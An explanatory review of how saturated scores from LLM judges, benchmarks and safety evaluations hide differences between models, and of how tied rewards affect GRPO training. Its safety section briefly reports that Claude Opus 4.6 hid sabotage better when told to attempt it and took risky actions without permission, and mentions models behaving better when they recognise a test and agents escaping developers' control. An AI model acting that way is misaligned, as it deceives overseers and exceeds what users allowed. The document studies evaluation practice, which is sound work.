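The averaging method failed on Qwen3 14B because the model's probabilities for the marks were a poor guide to quality, but the probe still extracted a useful signal from the activations. The probes in the table were trained on pairs in which GPT-4 had rated one response higher. Probes trained to distinguish strong models' output from weak models' output did almost as well. These probes may partly learn the style of strong models, which would help little in choosing between two excellent answers.

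A developer who can't see a judge's probabilities can grade each output several times and average the marks. This only works if the judge's marks involve some randomness, since otherwise every grading gives the same mark. In the example above, with one grading of each reply, the first reply scores higher 45% of the time, the two tie 42% of the time, and the second scores higher 13% of the time. With ten gradings of each, the first has the higher average about 90% of the time.

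The choice of scale hardly matters with enough gradings to average. When Son and colleagues averaged 64 gradings per solution from the GPT-OSS judges, asking whether the solution was correct produced almost the same ranking as asking for a score on a ten-point scale (rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.95).

All these methods can break ties caused by a coarse scale. A probe can also recover a difference in the judge's activations that is missing from its output, but no method here can recover a difference the model never detected. Averaging doesn't correct a consistent error. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found that one or two gradings were enough to make a judge's essay marks highly reproducible. But on three of four sets of English essays, even the most accurate judge was further from the human marks than two trained raters were from each other.

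A finer reading also can't make up for a criterion missing from the instructions, unless they are loose enough for the judge to consider it anyway. Two equally good outputs will still almost always get slightly different average marks, such as 8.21 and 8.19. The accuracy figures above don't show how often this creates a false winner, because every test pair had a response labelled as better.

### Judges that withhold the top marks

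Some automated judges give far fewer high marks than human raters do. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared the two on essays by learners of English, marked from 1 to 5 on traits such as grammar and vocabulary. In the human labels, 36% of the marks were 4 or 5, but none of the first five judges put more than 4% of its marks there. Three of these judges were language models, and the other two were versions of Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Rounding inflates the human figure, because the labels average two ratings and round halves up, but 25% of the individual human ratings were also 4 or 5.

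Such severity can hide differences among good outputs, just as generosity does. One version of Jev most often gave a 2 to essays that the human raters had placed at 3, 4 or 5, so good and mediocre essays shared a mark in the lower half of the scale. Adding one level to all its marks raised its exact agreement with the human labels from 13% to 50%, about as high as the agreement between the two human raters, but essays with the same mark remained tied.

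On six of the seven datasets with graded levels, Jev and all three language models gave lower marks on average than the human raters. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest several causes, including a reluctance to give top levels, an overly literal reading of the criteria, and conventions that the human raters knew but the instructions didn't mention. Their data can't distinguish between these. Automated graders aren't always too severe, though. One version of a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, matched the human labels on the learner essays 51% of the time, as often as the human raters matched each other.

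Unstated conventions might also explain why judges can be generous with chatbot responses and harsh with essays. A teacher may give a 5 to an essay that is excellent for a learner, while a model compares the same essay with fluent published prose. A typical chatbot response reads like fluent prose, so it would score well by that comparison.

Sunkavalli had 12 judges mark 977 Portuguese essays from 0 to 1000, and 11 of them were harsher than the human markers. On average, the harshest judge marked 189 points below the humans and the most lenient 30 points above. But the judges' correlations with the human marks all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, so correlation was almost useless for telling how harsh a judge was.

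The judges' marks also seemed to span a narrower range than the human marks. On average, the judges marked the weakest fifth of the essays 62 points above the human marks and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Some of this is a statistical artefact, because the essays with the highest human marks include some that happened to get a generous marker, and any second mark will tend to be lower.

To remove this artefact, Sunkavalli used English essays with two independent human marks, sorted the essays by one mark and compared the judges' scores with the other. The compression remained on two of the four essay sets, disappeared on one and reversed on the last. A developer therefore needs to check for compression on their own task.

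A judge's severity can also change between versions. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average mark for the same Portuguese essays by 133 points. A developer who updated the judge between two evaluations could mistake such a drop for a decline in the tested model, unless the new judge also re-marked the old outputs.

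## Benchmarks and safety evaluations at their ceilings

Many benchmarks avoid the problems of model judges by using questions with known answers and having a program mark the responses. But their scores still have a maximum, and on many of these benchmarks the leading models now score close together near it. Akhtar and colleagues tried to measure how common this is.

### An index of saturation

The team reviewed 61 reports on new models released between January 2022 and November 2025 by large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. The reports used 190 benchmarks. The team kept the text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had a usable leaderboard, then added others to cover more kinds of task. The final set had 60 benchmarks, the oldest more than nine years old.

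For each benchmark, they compared the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the uncertainty in the two scores:

$$R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1)}{m}+\dfrac{s_5(1-s_5)}{m}}},\qquad S=e^{-R^2}$$

Here *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>5</sub> are the two scores, *R* is the gap between them in standard errors, and *m* is the sample size. The saturation index *S* is 1 when the two models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. In the study, an index of 0.7 or more counts as high and 0.9 or more as very high. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation.

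Akhtar and colleagues set *m* to √*n*, where *n* is the number of questions, rather than to *n* itself, the natural choice. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and using *n* would leave the largest with almost no uncertainty.

The index depends heavily on the choice of *m*. Suppose the best model scores 96% on 1,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 94%. With *m* = √1,000, or about 32, the standard error of the gap is 5.5 percentage points, *R* is 0.37 and the index is 0.88, which is high. Raising *m* to 1,000 reduces the standard error to 1.0 points, which gives an *R* of 2.05 and a low index of 0.015.

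The study gives figures for five benchmarks, from which the last column of this table is calculated.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | Published index | Index with *m* = *n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
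| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

With the adjusted sample size, a benchmark of 1,000 questions can receive a "high" rating even when the best model leads the fifth-best by 3.3 ordinary standard errors. Researchers usually treat two standard errors as enough to call a difference real.

Some adjustment may be justified, because scores also vary with the prompt and the software around the model, and asking more questions doesn't remove that variation. But nothing suggests that the square root is the right size for the correction. The ordinary formula may also already overstate the uncertainty, since all the models answer the same questions and some of the luck in their scores cancels out.

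Using the full sample size can only lower the index, so it cannot raise the count of 29 saturated benchmarks. In the study's sensitivity check, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18%) stayed in the same category, though their order hardly changed (rank correlation 0.92). The index is therefore a reasonable guide to which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but the finding that nearly half are saturated depends on the sample-size adjustment.

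The index also ignores how close the scores are to 100%. The study treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so the best model is always at the ceiling. LiveBench has an index of 0.99 although its leading models score only about 79%, and Akhtar and colleagues describe it as stagnating rather than solved. When Majumdar sorted benchmarks by type of task, all the highly saturated mathematics benchmarks had near-perfect top scores. Natural Questions and QuAC, two benchmarks with more ambiguous questions, had saturated at much lower scores.

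### Age, size and secrecy

Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 43% had a high or very high index, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. The difference is not statistically significant on its own, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors when the researchers analysed all the properties together. One explanation is that developers keep tuning their models to familiar tests.

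The other consistent predictor was size. Benchmarks with more questions had lower indices, partly because the formula lowers the index as questions are added, even if the models' scores don't change. If the benchmark in the example above had 10,000 questions instead of 1,000 and the scores stayed at 96% and 94%, its index would fall from 0.88 to 0.66. More questions do make a benchmark better at separating models, but the formula's effect makes the correlation weak evidence for that.

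Keeping the questions secret made no measurable difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, for example, the true share among private benchmarks could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 93%. Secrecy could therefore have no effect or a large effect in either direction. Saturation also did not differ measurably between the 28 multiple-choice and 31 open-ended benchmarks, and this comparison is somewhat more informative because both groups are larger.

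### Errors in the answer key

Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems in 40 of the 60 benchmarks, including wrong answers and ambiguous questions. Such faults matter little while models fail often, but they can account for most of a very good model's failures. If the answer key is wrong on 3% of the questions, for example, a model that answers every question correctly scores only 97%.

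| True accuracy | Score | Share of failures caused by the key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48.5% | 3% |
| 90% | 87.3% | 21% |
| 99% | 96.0% | 75% |

A perfect model would score 97% on this benchmark. Another model could score higher by repeating some of the mistakes in the answer key, which might happen if it had seen the key during training.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) is a recent benchmark that is already near its ceiling. It contains 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, typically ones that a world expert could solve in about a day or less. The answers are numerical so that grading does not require a language-model judge. With web access, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50.

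Astra at first seemed to fail several more problems. When the researchers consulted the experts who had contributed them, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answer was correct each time. Each error in the answer key would have lowered Astra's score by two percentage points, as much as a real mistake. The one remaining failure is also debatable. The problem was to find a differential equation that produces a given curve. None of the five agents solved it, and the researchers admit that the intended solution plays on the wording of the question.

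Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 of the problems, three fewer than Astra, which also solved all of those 46. Each agent made only one full run, and if the two were equally good, the same agent would win all three of the remaining problems a quarter of the time. On one of the three, Opus kept hitting its output limit, although it had solved that problem in the version of the test without web access. The test clearly separates both agents from GLM 5.3, which solved 21 problems, but it can hardly rank Astra and Opus.

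A larger audit found that faulty benchmarks can both hide differences between models and create false ones. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review six physics benchmarks. Of the 308 errors they traced, 194 came from the benchmark materials, 95 from the grading program, and only 19 from the model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. On four of the benchmarks, they reviewed only questions the model had apparently failed on every attempt, so these figures don't mean that most questions were faulty.

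In one case, the model gave the tension in a rope as *P*/(3√6), and the answer key had √6*P*/18. The two expressions are equal, but the program compared only their form and gave no credit. In another case, the question was missing a convention that changes the answer by a factor of four.

The team then repaired or removed the faulty questions, corrected the grading and tested the models again.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6-Sol, before and after | Claude Fable 5, before and after | GPT-5.6-Sol's lead, before and after |
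|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 26.5% → 90.2% | 39.5% → 87.6% | −13.0 → +2.6 points |
| HLE-Physics | 47.3% → 78.7% | 47.0% → 75.7% | +0.3 → +3.0 points |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0% → 87.2% | 53.5% → 85.2% | +7.5 → +2.0 points |
| CritPt | 32.3% → 87.5% | 28.6% → 78.2% | +3.7 → +9.3 points |

Correcting the benchmarks turned GPT-5.6-Sol's 13-point deficit on PHYBench into a small lead and more than doubled its lead on CritPt, so the faults seem to have hidden a difference between the models. The scores before and after are not strictly comparable, because the corrected sets are smaller. HLE-Physics, for example, shrank from 202 questions to 116.

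A low score also doesn't prove that a benchmark has room left. CritPt looked far from saturated at the original 32%, but GPT-5.6-Sol scored 83% on the 56 problems that Ansari and colleagues reviewed when they marked its answers against solutions their own physicists had derived. They had not yet changed the wording of any question.

Some tests still separate models clearly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February 2026, reports results on OpenRCA, a test in which a model must find the cause of a software failure from system logs. Opus 4.6 scored 35%, Opus 4.5 27% and Sonnet 4.5 13%. The same three models were also tested on a simulated telephone-company helpdesk, where all scored between 98.0% and 99.3%.

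### Why full marks can't rule out a danger

A saturated benchmark is a bigger problem for a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release than for someone choosing between two chatbots, because many safety decisions depend on the model failing a test.

Suppose a developer wants to show that a model can't carry out a sophisticated cyberattack. Testing this directly would be difficult and dangerous, so the developer uses simpler hacking exercises that any model capable of the attack should solve. A model that fails them very probably can't carry out the attack, but one that passes may or may not be able to. Anthropic calls such tests "rule-out" evaluations.

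A pass also becomes less informative as models improve. Suppose the developer puts the chance of the dangerous ability at 10%, and 99% of models with the ability pass the test. If only 10% of models without it pass, a failure lowers the chance to about 0.1%, and a pass raises it to 52%, a serious warning. A few years later, 95% of models without the ability may pass too. A pass, even with full marks, then raises the chance only from 10% to 10.4%.

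A harder test can restore the information, but only if it is still easier than the dangerous task. Otherwise a model could fail the test and still be dangerous.

### Why near-zero misbehaviour can't rank safe models

Tests that count a model's faults have the same problem at the other end of the scale, near zero. Suppose a developer tests two models for a serious fault, such as secretly sabotaging the user's code, in 1,000 conversations each. One model does this once in 10,000 conversations and the other once in a million. The developer would find no sabotage in 90% of such tests of the first model and 99.9% of those of the second, so both will probably score zero. Over ten million conversations with users, however, the first would do it about 1,000 times and the second about ten times.

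If testers find no incidents in 1,000 conversations, the developer can be 95% confident only that the incident rate is below about 0.3%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 conversations without an incident. Both figures assume that the test conversations resemble real use and that the model doesn't behave better when it recognises a test.

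Developers can instead make the tests more provocative, so that misbehaviour becomes common enough to measure. Anthropic did this for Opus 4.6, adding harder tests of how the model handles harmful requests because the older ones were "nearing saturation". Harder tests separate models again, but the model that behaves better under unusual pressure may not behave better in ordinary use.

Separate figures for different kinds of misbehaviour can also help, because the overall rate can stay level while some behaviours get worse. Anthropic found that the overall rate of misaligned behaviour in Opus 4.6 was about as low as in Opus 4.5. But the newer model was better at hiding sabotage when told to attempt it, and more inclined to take risky actions without permission when operating a computer.

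### Saturated tests for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain thresholds of dangerous capability. One threshold is the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. The concern is that such a model could speed up AI development beyond what current safety methods can handle.

Anthropic had built a series of research tasks to show that its models were below this threshold. One task is to speed up a piece of low-level code. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 8 hours to make the code 200 times faster and 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. Opus 4.6 made it 190 times faster with Anthropic's standard scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work) and 427 times faster with an experimental one. The model also passed the thresholds on most of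 the other tasks, and Anthropic decided to stop using these tasks.

One test for a lower threshold was still informative. It consists of 45 difficult software repairs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Opus 4.6 solved 21.2 of them on average, about as many as Opus 4.5 and just short of the required 22.5. Some of the remaining failures may be grading errors, though. Akhtar and colleagues cite an OpenAI analysis in which many of the benchmark's frequently failed tasks rejected working solutions.

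In hacking, Opus 4.6 solved nearly all the exercises in a benchmark called Cybench when it had 30 attempts at each, and Anthropic concluded that its cyber tests could no longer track progress. The model scored only 66% on a second benchmark, CyberGym, so "saturated" here seems to mean that the tests no longer support a safety argument, rather than that no higher score is possible.

In the biological weapons evaluations, Claude Opus 4.6 passed all six thresholds in a set of short computational biology tasks, which no earlier Claude model had done. Anthropic then relied more on evidence from people. In a trial with experts, Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, and the protocols the experts produced still contained errors that would have made the protocols fail. More than a dozen specialists also questioned the model and found it useful for research but rarely original. Such trials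 are closer to the real danger than test questions are, but they are slow and involve few people, so they can detect only fairly large differences between models.

### A survey of 16 employees

For the research threshold, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolds and tools. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the other five and reported that all of them had either misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the result as 0 out of 16. Anthropic described the case for ruling out the ability as "more tenuous than for any previous model".

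METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this argument after Anthropic repeated it in a risk report the same month. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the survey provides little evidence about the level of risk. The survey had replaced the saturated tests, but its own scale was too coarse. The lowest probability a respondent could choose was "<50%", so someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 45% would have had to give the same answer, even though a 45% chance would be alarming.

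Contacting only the five people with worrying answers could also have biased the result, because the other eleven weren't prompted to reconsider. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question afterwards, so it thought a more accurate summary would be that fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one didn't answer.

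The survey's wording could also have encouraged low estimates. Respondents read that the survey was a main input for ruling the threshold in or out, and the key question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see". METR also had doubts, from its earlier experiments with software developers, that people can accurately judge how AI affects their own work.

METR also objected that a model could greatly accelerate AI research without completely replacing any researcher, for example by doing all the engineering and experiments while people chose the direction. A better survey would not solve this problem, because ruling out full automation does not rule out such acceleration.

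METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the model and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports that it was automating a dangerous field of research. With Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. But evidence from public use comes too late to inform the decision to release a model.

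METR's suggested improvements would mostly increase the survey's resolution. METR recommended more respondents, neutral wording, and either adding an answer option such as "<1%" or letting respondents enter any percentage. It also suggested tracking quantities such as the efficiency of training algorithms, which could reveal an acceleration in research without asking anyone's opinion.

### Measures without a maximum

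A test can stay useful after models pass it if the developer records how well they pass. The page *Claude Opus 4.6*, in an unofficial summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, compares Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview, the stronger model that followed it. On the code-speeding task, Mythos Preview made the code 399 times faster with the standard scaffold, compared with 190 times for Opus 4.6. Both results are well above Anthropic's threshold of 100, so a pass-or-fail score would not have distinguished the models.

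These speedups are hard to interpret. A 300-fold speedup is only 50% greater than a 200-fold one, but Anthropic estimates that a human expert needs five times as long to reach it. Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold with the experimental scaffold (the software around the model), which beat Mythos Preview's result with the standard one. A difference of this size can come from the scaffold as well as the model.

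Efficiency can also separate models with similar scores. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Mythos Preview scored about the same as Opus 4.6 but used about a fifth as many tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. This is an advantage for users, and it matters for safety if cost limits how widely someone could misuse a model. But it doesn't show whether the more efficient model can do anything the other can't.

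These measures have not removed the need for judgement. According to *Section 2*, another page of the same summary, Mythos Preview saturated many of Anthropic's concrete tests, and the company made judgement calls in concluding that catastrophic risks remained low. By then Anthropic had revised its policy to rely less on whether a model crosses a particular threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk.

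Anthropic's next risk report covered February to July 2026. The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company kept its "low" rating for automated research but was noticeably less confident in it, because its best task-based tests had saturated. A reader who looks only at the official rating can therefore miss that a developer has become less certain about a danger.

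Other developers have also taken part in assessments that don't depend on a single score. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined the risk that AI agents working inside these companies could escape their developers' control. An assessment like this has no maximum score and can include evidence that a benchmark leaves out. But its results are harder to compare between companies or from year to year, because verdicts may differ when the assessors' standards or access differ, even if the risk is the same.

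## What ties at the top do to training

Saturated scores affect what a model learns in reinforcement learning, because the training algorithm uses differences between scores to update the policy. If every response to a prompt gets the same score, the model learns nothing from comparing them. If the scores are almost the same, the algorithm may treat a trivial difference, or a judge's mistake, as a large difference in quality.

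### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Both problems are easy to see in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm. For each prompt, the policy writes a rollout group of *G* responses, often 8 or 16. A judge or a program gives each response a reward *r<sub>i</sub>*, and the algorithm calculates its advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here μ is the mean of the group's rewards and σ is their standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that adding a constant to all the rewards, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. Groups with very different rewards can therefore produce the same update.

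| Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.91 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Suppose three replies to the warfarin question score 0.90, and a fourth scores 0.95 because it also names paracetamol. The fourth reply gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as if it had scored 1 and the others 0. With two replies in a group, the advantages are always +1 and −1 unless the rewards tie.

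### When every reward is the same

In a tied group, both the numerator and σ are zero, and the algorithm sets the advantages to zero. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the probability of a tie for right-or-wrong rewards as *p<sup>G</sup>* + (1 − *p*)*<sup>G</sup>*, where *p* is the policy's success rate on the prompt.

| Success rate | Tied groups, *G* = 8 | Tied groups, *G* = 16 |
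|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | below 0.1% |
| 80% | 17% | 3% |
| 95% | 66% | 44% |
| 99% | 92% | 85% |

Larger groups help, but prompts with high success rates need many more responses. Bay and Yearick compare the average update from a small group with the average update from a very large one. To get 95% of the large-group update, a prompt with a 50% success rate needs 11 responses, and one with a 95% success rate needs 69.

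Ties are common. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of tied groups at 44% for groups of eight. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, found 28% to 45% when they trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Across 245 training runs, the share of tied groups early in training explained 62% of the variation in final accuracy. But the runs also differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size, so this doesn't show how much the ties themselves lowered accuracy.

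These figures include groups in which every response failed. As the policy improves, more ties occur at the top. *DAPO* (2025), a report on a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, shows the share of prompts with only correct responses rising throughout training. In *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), which trains agents to operate phone apps, the groups whose rewards vary little after training mostly have a mean reward near 1. Rubrics follow the same pattern. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) says that a fixed rubric "saturates from above".

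A rubric with many criteria produces fewer complete ties, but individual criteria can still stop contributing to training. If every response passes a criterion, it adds the same amount to every reward, and subtracting the mean removes that amount, however heavily the criterion is weighted.

*RuACT* (2026) reports a medical training run in which every response in the group passed the same 36% of the criteria and failed the same 25%. Dividing by σ then magnifies any differences on the remaining criteria. When every reply about warfarin passes the other nine criteria, the whole update depends on plain language, which is worth one point in twenty.

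Responses that all pass a criterion may still differ in how well they meet it. In *RuACT*, a second model graded such responses on the same criterion from 0 to 1, and the grades varied in 71% of cases. Any variation counted, however small, so some of it may be grading noise.

A tied prompt can also change the policy in unhelpful ways. Training objectives often include terms that keep the policy close to its starting point or keep its outputs varied. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance. The part of the update that came from rewards grew with the variance, while the part from these other terms stayed the same. On tied prompts, the policy is therefore updated only by the other terms, which don't measure quality. The team links this to reasoning that looks varied but barely depends on the prompt.

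### When the rewards are almost the same

A near-tie can do more harm than a tie, because GRPO gives it as much weight as a clear difference. Suppose eight answers each meet all ten criteria, but the judge wrongly fails one criterion in twenty. All eight scores tie in less than 2% of groups. In the rest, the judge's errors alone produce full-strength advantages. Random errors partly cancel over many prompts, but if the judge makes fewer errors on longer answers, for example, the policy learns to write longer answers.

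The problem grows as answers improve, because the real differences within a group shrink while the judge's errors may not. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses when such errors give an advantage the wrong sign. If the errors are normally distributed and as large as the true spread, a response that is truly one standard deviation better than the average of a large group gets a positive advantage 84% of the time. If the errors are four times as large as the true spread, this falls to 60%.

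One remedy is to skip the division by σ, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does. The rewards 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91 then give advantages of −0.0025 and +0.0075, a hundred times smaller than those from 0, 0, 0 and 1. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that skipping the division improved results when the rewards were noisy scores, but made little difference when they were right-or-wrong rewards in mathematics. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) analyses a compromise, dividing by the standard deviation of the whole training batch, which also keeps small differences small.

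Both remedies weaken real signals along with the noise. Bay and Yearick prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the size of GRPO's update is proportional to σ, or to σ² without the division by σ. When one response in eight fails, GRPO's update is 66% as strong as for an even split, other things being equal. Without the division, it is 44% as strong, so a rare but genuine failure on a nearly mastered prompt counts for less.

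### Discarding tied groups

*DAPO* popularised a simple response to ties, called dynamic sampling. The system discards every group whose responses are all correct or all wrong, and samples new prompts until the batch is full. The ByteDance team added dynamic sampling last in a series of changes to GRPO, and it raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50.

Generating the discarded responses takes computation. With groups of 16 and a 99% success rate, 85% of the groups tie, so filling a batch takes nearly seven times as many responses. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), a report on a model for Chinese school mathematics, gives a range of three to nine times in practice, though some of the extra responses were in usable groups left over once the batch was full. *DAPO* argues that the extra responses don't necessarily slow training, because the longest responses often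 determine how long sampling takes.

Discarding tied groups also changes what the policy learns. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that it biases training towards prompts of middling difficulty. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) shows that on hard prompts it strengthens the average penalty for wrong answers much more than the average reward for right ones. This is because most wrong answers to hard prompts come from all-wrong groups, which are discarded, while a right answer nearly always has wrong answers in its group, so the group is kept either way. Discarding does not always improve results. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), accuracy peaked around step 75, after which training did better without dynamic sampling.

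Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, tested whether the discarded prompts were still useful. They trained two models only on math problems that the starting model had solved in all eight attempts. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 35.8 |
| Standard GRPO | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| Three imaginary zero rewards added to each group | 30.7 | 35.9 |
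| Correct solutions with the final answer changed | 27.7 | 33.4 |
| Solutions the model wrote to be wrong | 31.5 | 41.2 |

Standard GRPO still helped a little, probably because a model that solves a problem eight times can fail on the ninth. The imaginary zeros give every correct solution the same positive advantage, so they strengthen the update without favouring better solutions. Changing only the final answer may be harmful because training then penalises the correct reasoning before it. Wrong solutions written out in full worked best because they gave the policy real mistakes to avoid.

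He and colleagues also add imaginary rewards to tied groups, and report accuracy gains of 4–6 points. Their method also covers all-wrong groups, which dominate early training, so its success doesn't contradict the poor result on Qwen3-4B. But none of this solves the problem of ties between excellent essays. Adding a deliberately bad essay would restore a difference in reward, but it wouldn't train the policy to prefer the best of the good ones.

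### Why an accurate reward can train slowly

A reward can rank every response correctly and still be a poor training signal if the scores are too close together. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They define accuracy as the share of response pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, and reward variance as the variance of its scores over the responses that the policy is likely to write. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

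$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}$$

when everything else stays the same. Suppose one reward model scores three answers 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and another scores them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. Both rank the answers identically, but the second has 900 times less variance, which raises this lower bound almost tenfold. The bound applies to true quality as well as to the reward.

To test the theory, the team trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with several reward models, using a strong reward model as a stand-in for true quality. One of the several was a compressed copy of the stand-in, with perfect accuracy but a variance of only 0.11. The others ranked 59–66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly and had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. True quality rose significantly more slowly with the perfectly accurate reward model than with the less accurate ones.

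After one pass through the data, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, 0.94, though these correlations are rough because there were so few reward models. Over longer training, the imperfect rewards lost their early advantage, as true quality under them levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

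Multiplying all the rewards by ten would raise their variance a hundredfold, but it would also magnify the noise in the update. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that such scaling didn't change the trends. GRPO's division by σ similarly rescales the rewards for each prompt, so it can't fully make up for a reward that barely separates responses. Best-of-N sampling doesn't have this problem because it uses only the ranking, so a perfectly accurate reward is always the best choice for it, however close the scores are.

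### Why errors among the best responses matter most

Low variance slows training, but errors in the ranking determine which policy training produces. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues study a policy that maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The optimal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by *e*<sup>*r*/β</sup>, where *r* is the response's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller β means stronger optimisation.

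Let *q* be a response's true quality and *f*(*q*) its reward. Zhang and colleagues make two assumptions:

- The true quality of the starting policy's responses is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so *q* works like a percentile.
- The rewards have the same uniform distribution. They may put responses in the wrong order, but they can't bunch them together.

The win rate, the chance that a response from the trained policy beats one from the starting policy, is then

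$$W=\int_0^1 w(u)\,f^{-1}(u)\,du,\qquad w(u)=\frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\,dv}$$

where *f*<sup>−1</sup>(*u*) is the true quality of a response with reward *u*, and *w*(*u*) is the weight it receives. So the win rate is an average of true quality in which high-reward responses count exponentially more. The KL divergence depends only on β, which makes it possible to compare different errors at the same distance from the starting policy.

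At β = 0.1, the top tenth of the rewards carries 63% of the weight and the bottom half less than 1%. A reward that ranks every response correctly gives a win rate of 90%. Reversing the order of the worst fifth makes almost no difference, but reversing the best fifth lowers the win rate to 85%.

As β approaches zero, all the weight moves to the responses with the highest reward. If the reward reverses the order of the best fraction *c* of responses, a response at percentile 1 − *c* gets the highest reward, so the win rate approaches 1 − *c*.

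### A reward with a flat top

Saturation is a different kind of error, because the best responses all get the same reward. This breaks the second assumption: a fraction *c* of the responses now shares a single reward, and *f*<sup>−1</sup> has no unique value there. The win rate has to come directly from the optimal policy. If the reward equals *q* up to 1 − *c* and stays at 1 − *c* above that, then

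$$W=\frac{\int_0^{1-c}q\,e^{q/\beta}\,dq+e^{(1-c)/\beta}\int_{1-c}^{1}q\,dq}{\int_0^{1-c}e^{q/\beta}\,dq+c\,e^{(1-c)/\beta}}$$

Dividing the top and bottom by *e*<sup>(1−*c*)/β</sup> makes the first integral in each vanish as β approaches zero. What remains is

$$W\to\frac{1}{c}\int_{1-c}^{1}q\,dq=1-\frac{c}{2}$$

The policy ends up producing only responses from the best fraction *c*, but training doesn't favor any of them over the others, so their average percentile is the middle of that range.

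The table compares the three rewards when *c* is 20%. The middle column uses a KL divergence of 1.6, or ln(1/*c*), which is the furthest the flat reward can move the policy.

| Reward among the best 20% | Win rate at KL 1.6 | Win rate with unlimited optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct order | 93% | 100% |
| Flat | 90% | 90% |
| Reversed order | 85% | 80% |

At the same distance, the flat top lowers the win rate by only about three percentage points. Its main drawback is that improvement then stops. The reversed reward is worse, because the win rate peaks at about 85% and then falls as optimisation continues.

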